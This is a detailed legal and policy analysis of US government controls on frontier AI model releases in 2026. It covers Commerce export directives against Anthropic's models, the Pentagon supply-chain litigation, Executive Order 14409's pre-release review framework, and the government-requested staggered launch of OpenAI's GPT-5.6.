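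The department could have acted more openly by using 0Y521, a category BIS keeps for items it wants to control before settling their permanent classification. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could use it to publish the technical parameters that worry the government, so that every developer would know where the threshold lies. A published control would also treat developers alike. It would not make remote use an export, however, so the department would still need a better legal argument or a new statute to restrict customers' access.

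### What a court could review

People who sue a federal agency usually rely on the Administrative Procedure Act. It lets a judge set aside a decision that is "arbitrary and capricious", for example because the agency ignored important evidence or gave a reason that its own records contradict. But the Export Control Reform Act (50 U.S.C. 4821) exempts functions carried out under it from the Administrative Procedure Act's rulemaking requirements and judicial review provisions. A company therefore cannot win just by showing that an "is informed" letter was badly reasoned.

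A company can still argue that an official acted outside the powers Congress granted, which lawyers call acting *ultra vires*, or that the official violated the Constitution. Neither claim is easy to win. Cremean (2026), in a law review article on export controls and AI, argues that courts will uphold export-related decisions. In Anthropic's separate lawsuit against the Pentagon, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected the company's *ultra vires* argument that President Trump had clearly exceeded his authority, though she ruled for the company on every other main claim (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026).

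Such a claim is more promising if it contests the meaning of "export", because that definition limits what the department has the power to license. A judge could accept everything officials believe about the danger of Mythos 5 and still find that the statute doesn't cover answering a prompt.

A constitutional claim could rest on due process, the right to a fair procedure. On 18 August 2026 the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, applied this right to Hesai, which the Pentagon had listed as a "Chinese military company". Unless the government can show a particular need for urgency, it must notify a company before labelling it a national-security risk, disclose the unclassified evidence and let it respond. Anthropic says officials made no such disclosure before the June order. The government would argue that the order was urgent because the model was already in public use.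 But it had let the launch go ahead after testing the safeguards, so a judge would probably ask what it learned in the three days after the launch.

Anthropic has not brought that case. It negotiated instead, which restored its models in less than three weeks. The challenge came from Legion LegalTech, an American company in San Jose that makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers. Its software team includes Canadians working from Canada. On 23 June, Legion sued in the federal district court in Washington, asked the court to set aside the directive and announced that it would seek an order blocking enforcement in the meantime. According to The Next Web, it called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" because a small company cannot catch up after falling behind while frontier models are advancing so quickly.

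MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion accuses the government of exceeding its authority under both the Export Control Reform Act and the statute on emergency economic powers. Legion also argues that the models and their answers are "informational materials", which the emergency statute protects from government control.

Lutnick withdrew the controls a week after Legion filed. He based the decision on the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, according to his statement in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The court does not appear to have ruled since. The government can argue that the suit is moot because Legion has its access back and there is no order left for a judge to set aside.

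Legion can reasonably argue that the suit is not moot. A defendant who voluntarily stops a disputed practice must normally make it "absolutely clear" that the practice will not resume, a test that Judge Lin applied against the Pentagon. Lutnick instead reserved the power to restore the restrictions. If the court nevertheless dismisses the suit as moot, BIS could issue another letter on the same theory, and the next developer would again have to comply first and contest the letter later.

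### The Pentagon's supply-chain designation

Anthropic's court case against the Pentagon was about purchasing, and no official claimed a power to stop the public from using Claude. The dispute still matters for releases because it put pressure on a developer. Anthropic estimated that the disputed measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, did not treat those terms as a danger at the time. It gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn it began insisting on a contract allowing "all lawful uses". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until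 5 p.m. on 27 February 2026 to agree, and the company refused on 26 February.

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced on X that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The formal designation followed on 3 March.

Hegseth relied on two statutes. Under 10 U.S.C. 3252, he can exclude a supplier from sensitive national-security systems if there is a risk that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" them. He must first consult procurement officials, find in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and tell Congress which alternatives he considered. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (41 U.S.C. 4713) gives him a separate power to exclude suppliers. Anthropic challenged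 each designation in a different court, and the courts reached opposite results.

| | Designation under 10 U.S.C. 3252 | Designation under the 2018 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court, Northern California | D.C. Circuit |
| Early ruling | 26 March: judge blocks the measures | 8 April: court declines to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic | 25 September: for the Pentagon, 2–1 |
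| Next step | Government expected to fight the ruling | Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October |

The Pentagon's reasons are in a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who was also negotiating the contract with Anthropic. He wrote that the company could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation, and that the Pentagon would be running a "black box controlled by a hostile party". He cited Anthropic's insistence on its terms and its statements to the press as evidence of hostility.

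The litigation showed that this had little basis. Anthropic submitted evidence that it cannot access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test every new model before using it. The government did not dispute this and instead raised the concern that Anthropic might poison a future version. But it conceded that Claude was no riskier as a technology than other companies' models, and that no statute allowed Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings.

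The documents had other problems. Michael dated his memorandum 2 March, three days after Hegseth had announced the result. Pentagon regulations required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, who had not written one. Hegseth did not discuss any less intrusive measure in his letters to Congress. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Anthropic's chief executive about the contract, saying "I think we are very close here."

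Judge Lin concluded that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company due process. She also found that the designation did not meet the statute's definition, which she read as aimed at covert sabotage, not at a supplier that openly refuses a contract term. Her ruling leaves the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude. *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (Huamani, 2026) reported that the government was expected to fight the ruling.

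Thayer (2026), who defends the designation in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, agrees that national security should not end judicial review, but argues that the judge gave too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful uses of its product. That uncertainty is a good reason to choose another supplier, but a weaker reason to ban Anthropic's business with contractors in unrelated fields, a ban the government itself stopped defending.

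The D.C. Circuit was more willing to trust the Pentagon. In April, it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that in September Judges Katsas and Rao held, over Judge Henderson's dissent, that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding that continued use of Claude in its systems posed a risk covered by the 2018 Act.

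The courts interpreted different statutes, so both rulings can formally stand. But they differ on how much a judge should defer to the military and on whether a supplier must have shown hostile intent before officials can treat it as a threat. In its petition for rehearing, Anthropic argued that the majority had given the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of a bad motive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that the company also accused Hegseth of failing to give it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required.

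Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the panel for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to a narrower kind of threat. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are weak evidence for that forecast. The petition for rehearing was still pending in November.

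Whoever wins, the lawsuits have made public far more about this decision than anyone outside government knows about the Commerce directive. The government had to produce its reasons and filed the whole record in the California case on the public docket. Anthropic did not see the documents behind the formal determination until after it sued. The exemption in export law makes similar disclosure less likely for an "is informed" letter, because a judge who cannot review the department's reasoning has less cause to ask for the evidence behind it.

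### Emergency powers and the Defense Production Act

President Trump could try the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the basis of most American sanctions. It covers many dealings in which a foreigner has an interest, not just exports, so using it would avoid part of the argument about what counts as an export. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. But the act's Berman Amendment, which Legion invokes, protects "informational materials", and a court might well find that these include a model's written answers. Harvard Law Review considers this route even weaker than export control. Executive Order 13873, an existing emergency order on information technology, fits no better, because its purpose is to keep foreign adversaries' products out of the United States.

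The government has so far turned to the Defense Production Act to obtain information or services from AI developers. President Biden used it in 2023 to require reports on large models. In February 2026, Hegseth threatened to use it to make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions, and also threatened to blacklist the company. Judge Lin saw a contradiction in treating Anthropic as both essential to national security and a danger to it. Hegseth did not carry out the threat to compel supply, so no court had to decide whether the Act allowed it. Neither episode is a precedent for using the Act to keep a model from the public.

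## Executive Order 14409 and the unpublished review framework

Ten days before the Commerce directive, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which offered a gentler way to handle a model like Fable 5. Under the order, developers can show the government their most capable models early and choose with officials who gets access next. The five-page order is public, but officials have not published the framework they wrote to carry it out. Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from people who spoke to reporters anonymously.

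### What section 3 sets up

The review process is in section 3 of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). President Trump gave three officials 60 days to set it up: the Treasury Secretary; the Defense Secretary, acting through the director of the National Security Agency (NSA); and the Homeland Security Secretary, acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The NSA intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, while CISA defends the government's civilian networks. The three officials had to consult White House advisers and the Commerce Department.

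Section 3(a) calls for a classified benchmark of how well AI models can hack, and a threshold above which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The label depends only on cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not be covered, although CAISI also tests for biological risks. Assessments are to be shared with developers and researchers "as appropriate", which lets officials decide whether a developer learns how close its model came to the threshold.

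The NSA director has the most important power in the section, but its extent is unclear. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that the director will decide which models the government may evaluate before release. The text also allows a narrower reading. It assigns "such a determination" to the director just after a clause about determining the threshold, so the director might only set the threshold and leave others to judge whether a given model has reached it. Section 3(b) lets a developer ask "the Federal Government" whether its model qualifies, without naming an office. Developers need to know who makes that decision if the threshold involves judgement. It hardly matters if the threshold is a test score, because anyone who runs the benchmark should get the same answer.

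Before deciding, the director must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser and the head of CISA. The director need not consult the Commerce Department, which is surprising because CAISI, which is part of the department, has experience testing frontier models. The Congressional Research Service pointed out in July that the order left unclear which organisations should do technical work such as developing the benchmark.

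Under the voluntary framework in Section 3(b), a developer can ask whether a model qualifies, give the government access to it with protections for the developer's secrets and intellectual property, and work with officials to select trusted partners. The stated purpose of early access is to promote "secure innovation" and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. Elsewhere in the order, President Trump gives rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as examples of infrastructure operators that might use covered models for defence. The order contains no criteria for choosing partners and no way for a rejected organisation to appeal.

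The order also has no rule for what happens if officials find something alarming. Section 3 doesn't let them extend their access or forbid the release, and it doesn't require them to give the developer a written result. As written, the order would allow a developer to release a model the day after the review ends, even if officials gave a serious warning on the last day.

### When the 30 days run

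News reports often describe the government's 30 days as a wait before public release. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), for example, reported that the government could vet systems for up to a month "before their public release", and WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* gave a similar account. But section 3(b) provides for access of up to 30 days before developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners". The word "other" implies that the government is itself a trusted partner. A developer that follows the whole process would therefore release a model in three steps:

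1. The government gets access for up to 30 days.
2. Trusted partners, chosen jointly by the developer and officials, get access.
3. The public gets access.

The order limits how long the government can have a model before the partners get it, but sets no limit on the time between partner access and public release. That second period can be long. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview for its Glasswing partners nine weeks before it released Fable 5 to everyone, though these were different models. The order also sets no minimum, so a developer could in principle keep the partner stage to a single day. But officials help choose the partners, and they could delay a release by choosing slowly.

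The 30 days may also start late. Officials can hardly tell whether a model passes a hacking benchmark without testing it, so they may need some access before anyone knows that the model is covered. The order does not settle whether that time counts toward the 30 days.

### What the disclaimer of licensing rules out

Under section 3(c), nothing in the section "shall be construed to authorize" a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing or releasing AI models. Officials therefore can't cite section 3 as authority to make developers wait for permission.

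The clause does not authorise licensing, but it does not forbid it either. Section 5(a) preserves whatever authority the law already gives an agency, including the Commerce Department's power over exports, however far that extends. Lutnick could therefore require a licence for two models ten days later without contradicting the text of the order. The clause also covers only mandatory requirements, so it does not affect an informal request, even one that a company feels unable to refuse.

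Developers could not enforce the clause in any case, because under section 5(c) the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court. If officials insisted on keeping a model for 45 days, the developer would need some other law to sue under. So would an organisation that officials left off the list of trusted partners for political reasons. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* illustrates that danger with a hypothetical case in which the Republican National Committee gets early access before an election and its Democratic counterpart does not.

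Just Security argues that the president gave up little by saying the order creates no licensing requirement, because he could not lawfully have created one without a statute and the order cites none. It predicts that courts would immediately stop any permit scheme without plausible statutory backing. The Commerce directive, however, showed that a disputed legal claim can keep a model offline for weeks before a judge considers it. The directive did not directly test the prediction, because Lutnick cited statutes.

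Some critics think the order amounts to licensing. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the order was really setting up an involuntary approval regime, and cites the Commerce directive and the limits on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 later that month as proof. The Center for American Progress calls the directive a "stark contradiction" of section 3(c). The directive does contradict the policy that the clause seemed to announce, but not the clause's wording, and the Commerce Department would have had the same export powers without the order. The critics have better evidence in Kessler's testimony about the tools his bureau could use against developers that did not follow the order's process. A voluntary process works differently once an official has said publicly what may happen to developers that stay out.

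The order could also make formal licensing easier to introduce later. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* reads section 3(c) as ruling out an "FDA for AI", a body that would approve models as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. But it observes that the same section provides what such a regime would need most, a government test for whether a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. If Congress wanted to attach legal consequences to that threshold, the test would already exist.

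### How 90 days became 30

President Trump had nearly signed a different version twelve days earlier. On 19 May the Office of the National Cyber Director briefed companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and the start-up Reflection AI on the plan, according to Reuters' *White House briefs AI firms on plans for model review* (2026), citing the Information. Fortune (2026) reported that the draft let companies voluntarily submit their most advanced models to national security agencies up to 90 days before release. The White House invited the leaders of five large AI companies to a signing ceremony on 21 May. It cancelled about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already in the air, according to Lawfare.

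Trump said he had postponed the order because he "didn't like certain aspects of it". He worried that it would get in the way of America's lead over China and "could have been a blocker", as Insurance Journal's *Trump Postpones Signing AI Security Order Over Parts He Disliked* (2026) reported. Between Wednesday night and Thursday morning he had spoken with David Sacks, Elon Musk of xAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). One Axios source said that Trump "just hates regulation" and that Sacks hated the order too.

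Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) points to a scheduling problem. Some of its four sources said that several chief executives could not attend the ceremony. That might explain why the signing was moved but not why the text changed, and the president himself blamed the text. The calls probably mattered, though their timing alone doesn't prove what anyone said in them. The industry was also divided. The Washington Times (2026) noted reports that OpenAI had supported the order, while others feared that a 90-day window would delay their products or stop them from sharing models with allied countries that run their own safety tests.

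According to WIRED, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles revived the proposal with Bessent and Cairncross despite initial resistance from Sacks. A source told Axios (*Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, 2026) that Sacks had won concessions, including the 30-day window, a scope limited to advanced models, and a voluntary framework when some were pushing for a mandatory one. The May draft was already voluntary, so he seems to have defended that part of the text rather than changed it.

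Apart from the cut from 90 days to 30, the signed order is largely the same as a draft that The Washington Post obtained, according to a summary in GigaLaw's *Trump Signs Executive Order Giving Government Preview of AI Models*. The effective size of the cut is uncertain. The Washington Times describes the 90 days as ending at public launch and the 30 days as ending at release to trusted partners. If that describes the draft exactly, the public's wait shrank by less than 60 days, because the partner stage now follows the 30 days.

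### What is known of the review framework

Officials negotiated the framework with developers over the summer. The talks covered benchmarks, timelines and who could access new models, according to The News International's *White House prepares voluntary standards for advanced AI releases* (2026), which drew on a Financial Times report. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI commented on a draft. A White House official told Axios on 3 August that the framework had been complete by the deadline (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

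President Trump had required secrecy only for the benchmark and the threshold. Constantin (2026) points out in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the framework itself is not classified. The White House official did not dispute this, but told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

The table treats information as official if it comes from the order or from a White House official speaking for the administration. It separates this from what reporters learned from other unnamed people.

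| Subject | What is known | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | Finished by the deadline of 1 August | Official |
| Threshold | Classified and based on cyber capability | Official |
| Models covered | Closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks | Reported |
| Open-weight models | Outside the framework | Reported |
| Government access | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners | Official |
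| Version submitted | As close to the public release as possible | Reported |
| Security during review | High-security storage, detailed access logs and limits on employees' access | Reported |
| Reviewers | Officials from across the administration, with no single office in charge | Reported |
| Trusted partners | Developers and officials select them together | Official |
| | No names or clear rules on whether foreign governments qualify | Reported |
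| Briefing on 4 August | The meeting took place | Official plan, widely reported |
| | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI attended, among others | Reported |

Most of the reported contents come from Axios' *Scoop* (2026), whose sources had heard about the meetings at the White House. Other outlets reported some of the same points, but they may have spoken to the same few people, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than independent reporting would be.

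**Models covered.** Unlike the order's definition, the reported one requires that a model be closed, and it refers to national security risks in general rather than only to hacking. Axios reports that neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national security risk" has a clear definition. The classified threshold may be more precise, but a developer would then have to ask the government whether its model is covered. Companies with less advanced systems will probably fall outside the framework.

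*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people who said the policy would not apply to open-weight models. According to Axios, the framework also explicitly states that nothing in it restricts open models once they are released. The order did not require this exemption.

The exemption is easiest to defend for Chinese developers. A source in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the US government's "good graces", and that "China doesn't care about that." Open models also still lag behind the best closed ones. But an early look is most valuable when a model can't be recalled after release, and American developers of open models might well have agreed to give the government one. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs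 aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) found that companies working with open weights did not know whether they could submit their models. Some feared that customers would prefer closed models that appeared to have government approval, while others expected to catch up faster because they faced fewer obstacles.

**Employees' access.** Axios reported that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the 30 days, but did not make clear whose employees. Nolan takes this to mean the developer's own staff. If so, the framework would address internal use, which many proposals leave out. Developers often use a new model internally long before they release it, and Helen Toner's concern about leaks and misuse applies to that period. But the order calls for protection against insider risk as a condition of the government's access, so it is at least as likely that the limits apply to officials who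 handle a developer's model. Under Nolan's reading, a developer would lose the use of its best model for a month, while under the other it would know that few outsiders had access.

Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release, not early versions. This lets testers examine something close to what the public will get, perhaps including its safeguards. But just before a launch, a developer has the least time to make changes and the most commercial reason to resist them.

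The order made the NSA director responsible for the threshold, but no comparable official has emerged for the review as a whole. A mixed group of officials can bring together expertise in hacking, infrastructure and commerce, but it also makes it harder for a developer to know whose objection counts and for Congress to know whom to question.

**Foreign partners.** Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether foreign governments could be trusted partners. The European Union declined to comment and Britain did not respond. If Britain's AI Security Institute counts as a trusted partner, a developer in the programme may have to wait until the American review is over before letting the institute start its own tests. If it doesn't count, the order has no clear rule on whether the developer may share the model with it at all.

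The White House briefed companies at staff level on 4 August. SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) named Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia, and Forlini (2026) added Microsoft. The administration said it was engaging with "many more" companies than the three that had commented on the draft, but a source told Nolan that only a handful were in the room. According to Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026), open-source developers largely missed the preview.

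Semafor reported that officials told the companies they would not publish the framework, but promised a public event later in August to promote it. Its sources worried that companies outside the briefing might decline to take part because they knew too little about the process. That would defeat the purpose of a voluntary programme, which can review only the models that developers submit.

A campaign to publish the framework has not yet succeeded. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the framework was still unreleased, and Conner (2026) wrote the same in *The Many Open Questions* on 13 October.

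### The review of GPT-6 Astra

The clearest case of a review since August is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In early August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in the model, the highest level on its scale. As its safety policy required, it slowed development until it had stronger safeguards. A White House official told Axios that the company had "voluntarily informed the administration" of the delay (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

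OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later confirmed in Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) that the administration had reviewed Astra. He called the review a "productive process" and stressed that it was voluntary, adding, "But we of course did it." OpenAI may have agreed because it values outside testing, because of what happened to Anthropic in June, or both.

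OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Such a model probably meets the government's threshold. But the overview covers OpenAI's own tests and safeguards, not the government's review. Altman's published remarks do not show whether the NSA director designated Astra as covered, what the reviewers found or whether OpenAI changed anything as a result.

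OpenAI released the model only 33 days after the framework's deadline. If officials waited for the framework before starting, a full 30-day review would have left at most three days for trusted partners. Either officials started earlier under some other arrangement, they finished the review sooner, or the partner stage was very short or did not happen. Outsiders cannot tell which, so they cannot tell whether the first known review after August followed the order's three steps.

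## The limited release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request

Officials examined GPT-5.6 before the public could use it, as they later did with GPT-6 Astra. In June 2026, before the review framework existed, the administration asked OpenAI to limit the model's launch, and the company agreed. For 13 days, only organisations whose names OpenAI had shared with the government could use the model. No statute or licence requirement obliged OpenAI to do this.

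### From the request to the public launch

Two White House offices, the National Cyber Director's and the one that advises the president on science and technology, made the request, according to a source cited in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*. Axios called it the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Officials had opposed wider access to Claude Mythos Preview in April, but only after Anthropic had given the model to its partners.

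On Wednesday 24 June, Altman told staff about the limited preview and discussed GPT-5.6 with Lutnick, who had signed the Commerce directive against Anthropic 12 days earlier. Axios' source said Lutnick wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model. Gizmodo's *The Government Boot Is Coming Down on AI*, which relies on reporting by The Information, says Lutnick advised against even the limited launch until other agencies had signed off. If so, OpenAI had received one request from the White House and a stricter one from the Commerce Department. Gold reported in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* that AI companies were confused about which agency was in charge.

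OpenAI launched the preview on Friday 26 June, the day Lutnick let selected American organisations return to Mythos 5. The company wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it didn't believe "this kind of government access process should become the long-term default", because the process kept the best tools from users, including cyber defenders. Altman's post on X, quoted by the Center for American Progress, began "Bad news" and explained that OpenAI had been planning an open launch.

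A source told Axios that the government had intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI's own tests partly support that description. On ExploitBench, a hacking benchmark, Sol, the most powerful version of GPT-5.6, was competitive with Mythos Preview while generating about a third as much text. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some building blocks of an attack, but did not assemble a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI therefore placed it below the "critical" cyber level in its safety policy. The administration evidently used a lower threshold for intervening than OpenAI's "critical" level, and did not publish it.

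Officials had a reason to want a delay even if the model was below OpenAI's top risk category. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* reports that they expected the staged launch to help American intelligence agencies identify threats before criminals and hostile governments could get the model.

CAISI ran more tests during the preview, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions, according to Axios. Late on Tuesday 7 July, OpenAI announced that the public launch would follow on Thursday. On launch day, Altman told CNBC that the company had made "many changes" during a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick, Bessent and other officials. Smillie (2026) notes in *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.* that Altman did not say what the changes were. Without those details,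 it is hard to judge how much the delay improved safety. Anthropic, by contrast, had described the classifier it added to Fable 5.

### How customers got approval

The preview began with 20 partners, some of whom could use the model through Amazon's Bedrock platform, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Quartz (2026). OpenAI did not name the partners. It planned to add more, including some international ones, the following week.

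OpenAI described the government's role in three ways. Its public announcement said it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government, which could mean only that it notified officials. In a 25 June memo to staff, obtained by The Information, Altman wrote that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". In a launch-day briefing, executives said that OpenAI sent the government a list and received feedback. WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them* reports that the executives could not share details of how the White House was approving customers.

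Officials' feedback amounts to approval if OpenAI removes every customer they object to. The published accounts do not show whether officials objected to anyone, or whether OpenAI gave any customer access despite an objection. They also give no criteria for choosing customers, so a hospital or security firm that wanted access could not have known what to put in an application, or whether to send it to OpenAI or the White House. The partners for Mythos 5 were at least listed in an annex to a signed letter.

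The two sides also disagreed about how the preview ended. According to Smillie, OpenAI said it had received a green light from government leaders. A White House official told Axios that "No such permission is required or granted" and that the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies". Both statements can be true under de facto licensing. The official's version also helps the government legally, because a court has no decision to review if nobody granted permission.

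### What refusing might have cost

Roytburg and Nolan (2026) point out in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that OpenAI presented its decision as voluntary. The Center for American Progress thinks it was voluntary in name only. It argues that the Commerce directive was an implicit threat to every frontier model developer, and that OpenAI must have noticed what had happened to Anthropic. The timing supports this. When OpenAI agreed to the limited launch, both of Anthropic's models were still offline, and the official who had signed the directive was personally discussing GPT-5.6 with Altman.

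But OpenAI had been working with the administration on this release since before Anthropic's shutdown, according to Axios' source. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reports that in late April White House officials had briefed OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on early plans for vetting models. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Altman visited the White House on 3 June, nine days before the directive, and wrote that the executive order "gets the balance right". OpenAI may also have wanted some delay for its own reasons. It said in its announcement that it was phasing the release partly because it was uncertain how people might use such a capable model, and outside testers were going to keep attacking the safeguards during the preview.

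This history is good evidence that OpenAI would have shown officials the model without any threat, but weaker evidence that it would have kept the model from the public, since Altman said the company had been planning an open launch until the government made its request.

Officials may not have intended a threat. According to Digital Today, The Information reported on 13 June that the White House had no plan to extend the export controls to other AI companies. A government official said the controls on Anthropic stemmed from its refusal to fix vulnerabilities. That should have reassured a company that cooperated, but every developer could also see that the government had punished a refusal. OpenAI could have believed the report and still concluded that agreeing was safer.

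The request also placed a fairly small burden on OpenAI. Lakier (2026) argues in *Enforcing the First Amendment in an Era of Jawboning*, a law review article on informal government pressure, that companies give in most easily when compliance costs them little. Radio stations, for example, could drop a few songs without changing their business. In the early 1960s, President Kennedy threatened steel companies with antitrust investigations and the loss of Pentagon contracts to make them hold down their prices, but they raised them again within a year because obeying was expensive. A two-week preview is much closer to dropping a few songs. OpenAI might have resisted a request to keep GPT-5.6 from the public for a year, so its agreement in June does not show that the government can get any restriction it asks for.

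OpenAI said it chose a limited launch because it was "the strongest path to broader availability". This implies that it expected an open launch to lead to a longer or worse delay. The decision was legally voluntary, but OpenAI probably would not have made it if it had thought it could refuse without consequences.

### Why a request is harder to contest than an order

When Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued over the Commerce directive, it could challenge a dated letter, signed by Lutnick, that cited specific legal powers. A company that wanted to sue over GPT-5.6 would have had to start with anonymous accounts of a conversation and passages from a leaked memo. It could not have argued that officials misread a statute, because they did not cite one. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* similarly argued that when the White House made its April request to Anthropic, it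 had no specific authority to block a release and relied on the threat of making a poor relationship worse.

If officials state no standard, nobody can show that they misapplied one. Companies may also restrict themselves more than officials want. Lakier describes how the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses American broadcasters, warned radio stations in 1971 about "drug-oriented" lyrics and then sent them a list of 22 songs. Stations pulled the songs, and some stopped playing everything by certain artists. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, expects something similar in AI. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic’s Mythos* quotes his prediction that unexplained export controls will make companies "slow-walk new models".

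It is also unclear who could sue. OpenAI is the obvious candidate, but Lakier finds that the direct targets of informal pressure rarely go to court, because the officials pressuring them can also investigate them, audit them or block their mergers. OpenAI would also need the administration's goodwill for its next model.

A customer left out of the preview has less to fear from officials, but its case would be harder to prove. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and several social media users complained that federal officials had pressured platforms into removing posts. The Supreme Court dismissed the case because the plaintiffs had not shown that government pressure, rather than the platforms' own policies, caused specific removals. An OpenAI customer would have stronger evidence than those plaintiffs, because Altman publicly blamed the government for the limited launch. But OpenAI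 had also given its own reasons for a phased release, and the government could argue that the company would have started with a small group anyway.

Even a customer who could prove the cause would have had little to gain from suing. The preview ended after 13 days, before most lawsuits could have produced a ruling. To get a court order against officials, a plaintiff must usually show that they will apply pressure again, and past pressure does not prove that. Congress has also never created a general right to sue federal officials for damages over First Amendment violations, though it has created one against state officials.

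### Whether the *Vullo* test could apply

The main Supreme Court precedent on informal government pressure is *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo regulated insurance companies in New York. According to the National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group, she told executives of Lloyd's of London in a private meeting that she would be less interested in pursuing unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. The Court unanimously held that this, if true, violated the First Amendment.

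A plaintiff bringing such a claim must plausibly allege that the official's conduct "could be reasonably understood to convey a threat of adverse government action" and that the official aimed to punish or suppress the plaintiff's speech. To decide whether conduct conveys a threat, judges look at the official's power, the words used, the recipient's reaction and whether the official mentioned consequences. The threat can be implicit, and an offer to overlook violations can be as coercive as a threat to prosecute them.

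Someone challenging the GPT-5.6 request could reasonably argue that it was coercive, because Lutnick had just used his power against a comparable model and OpenAI gave up its planned launch. The argument would be weaker on what Lutnick said to Altman, since no transcript of their conversation is public. The government would also quote Altman, who said of the testing, "I think that's good as long as the process is understandable, fair and quick".

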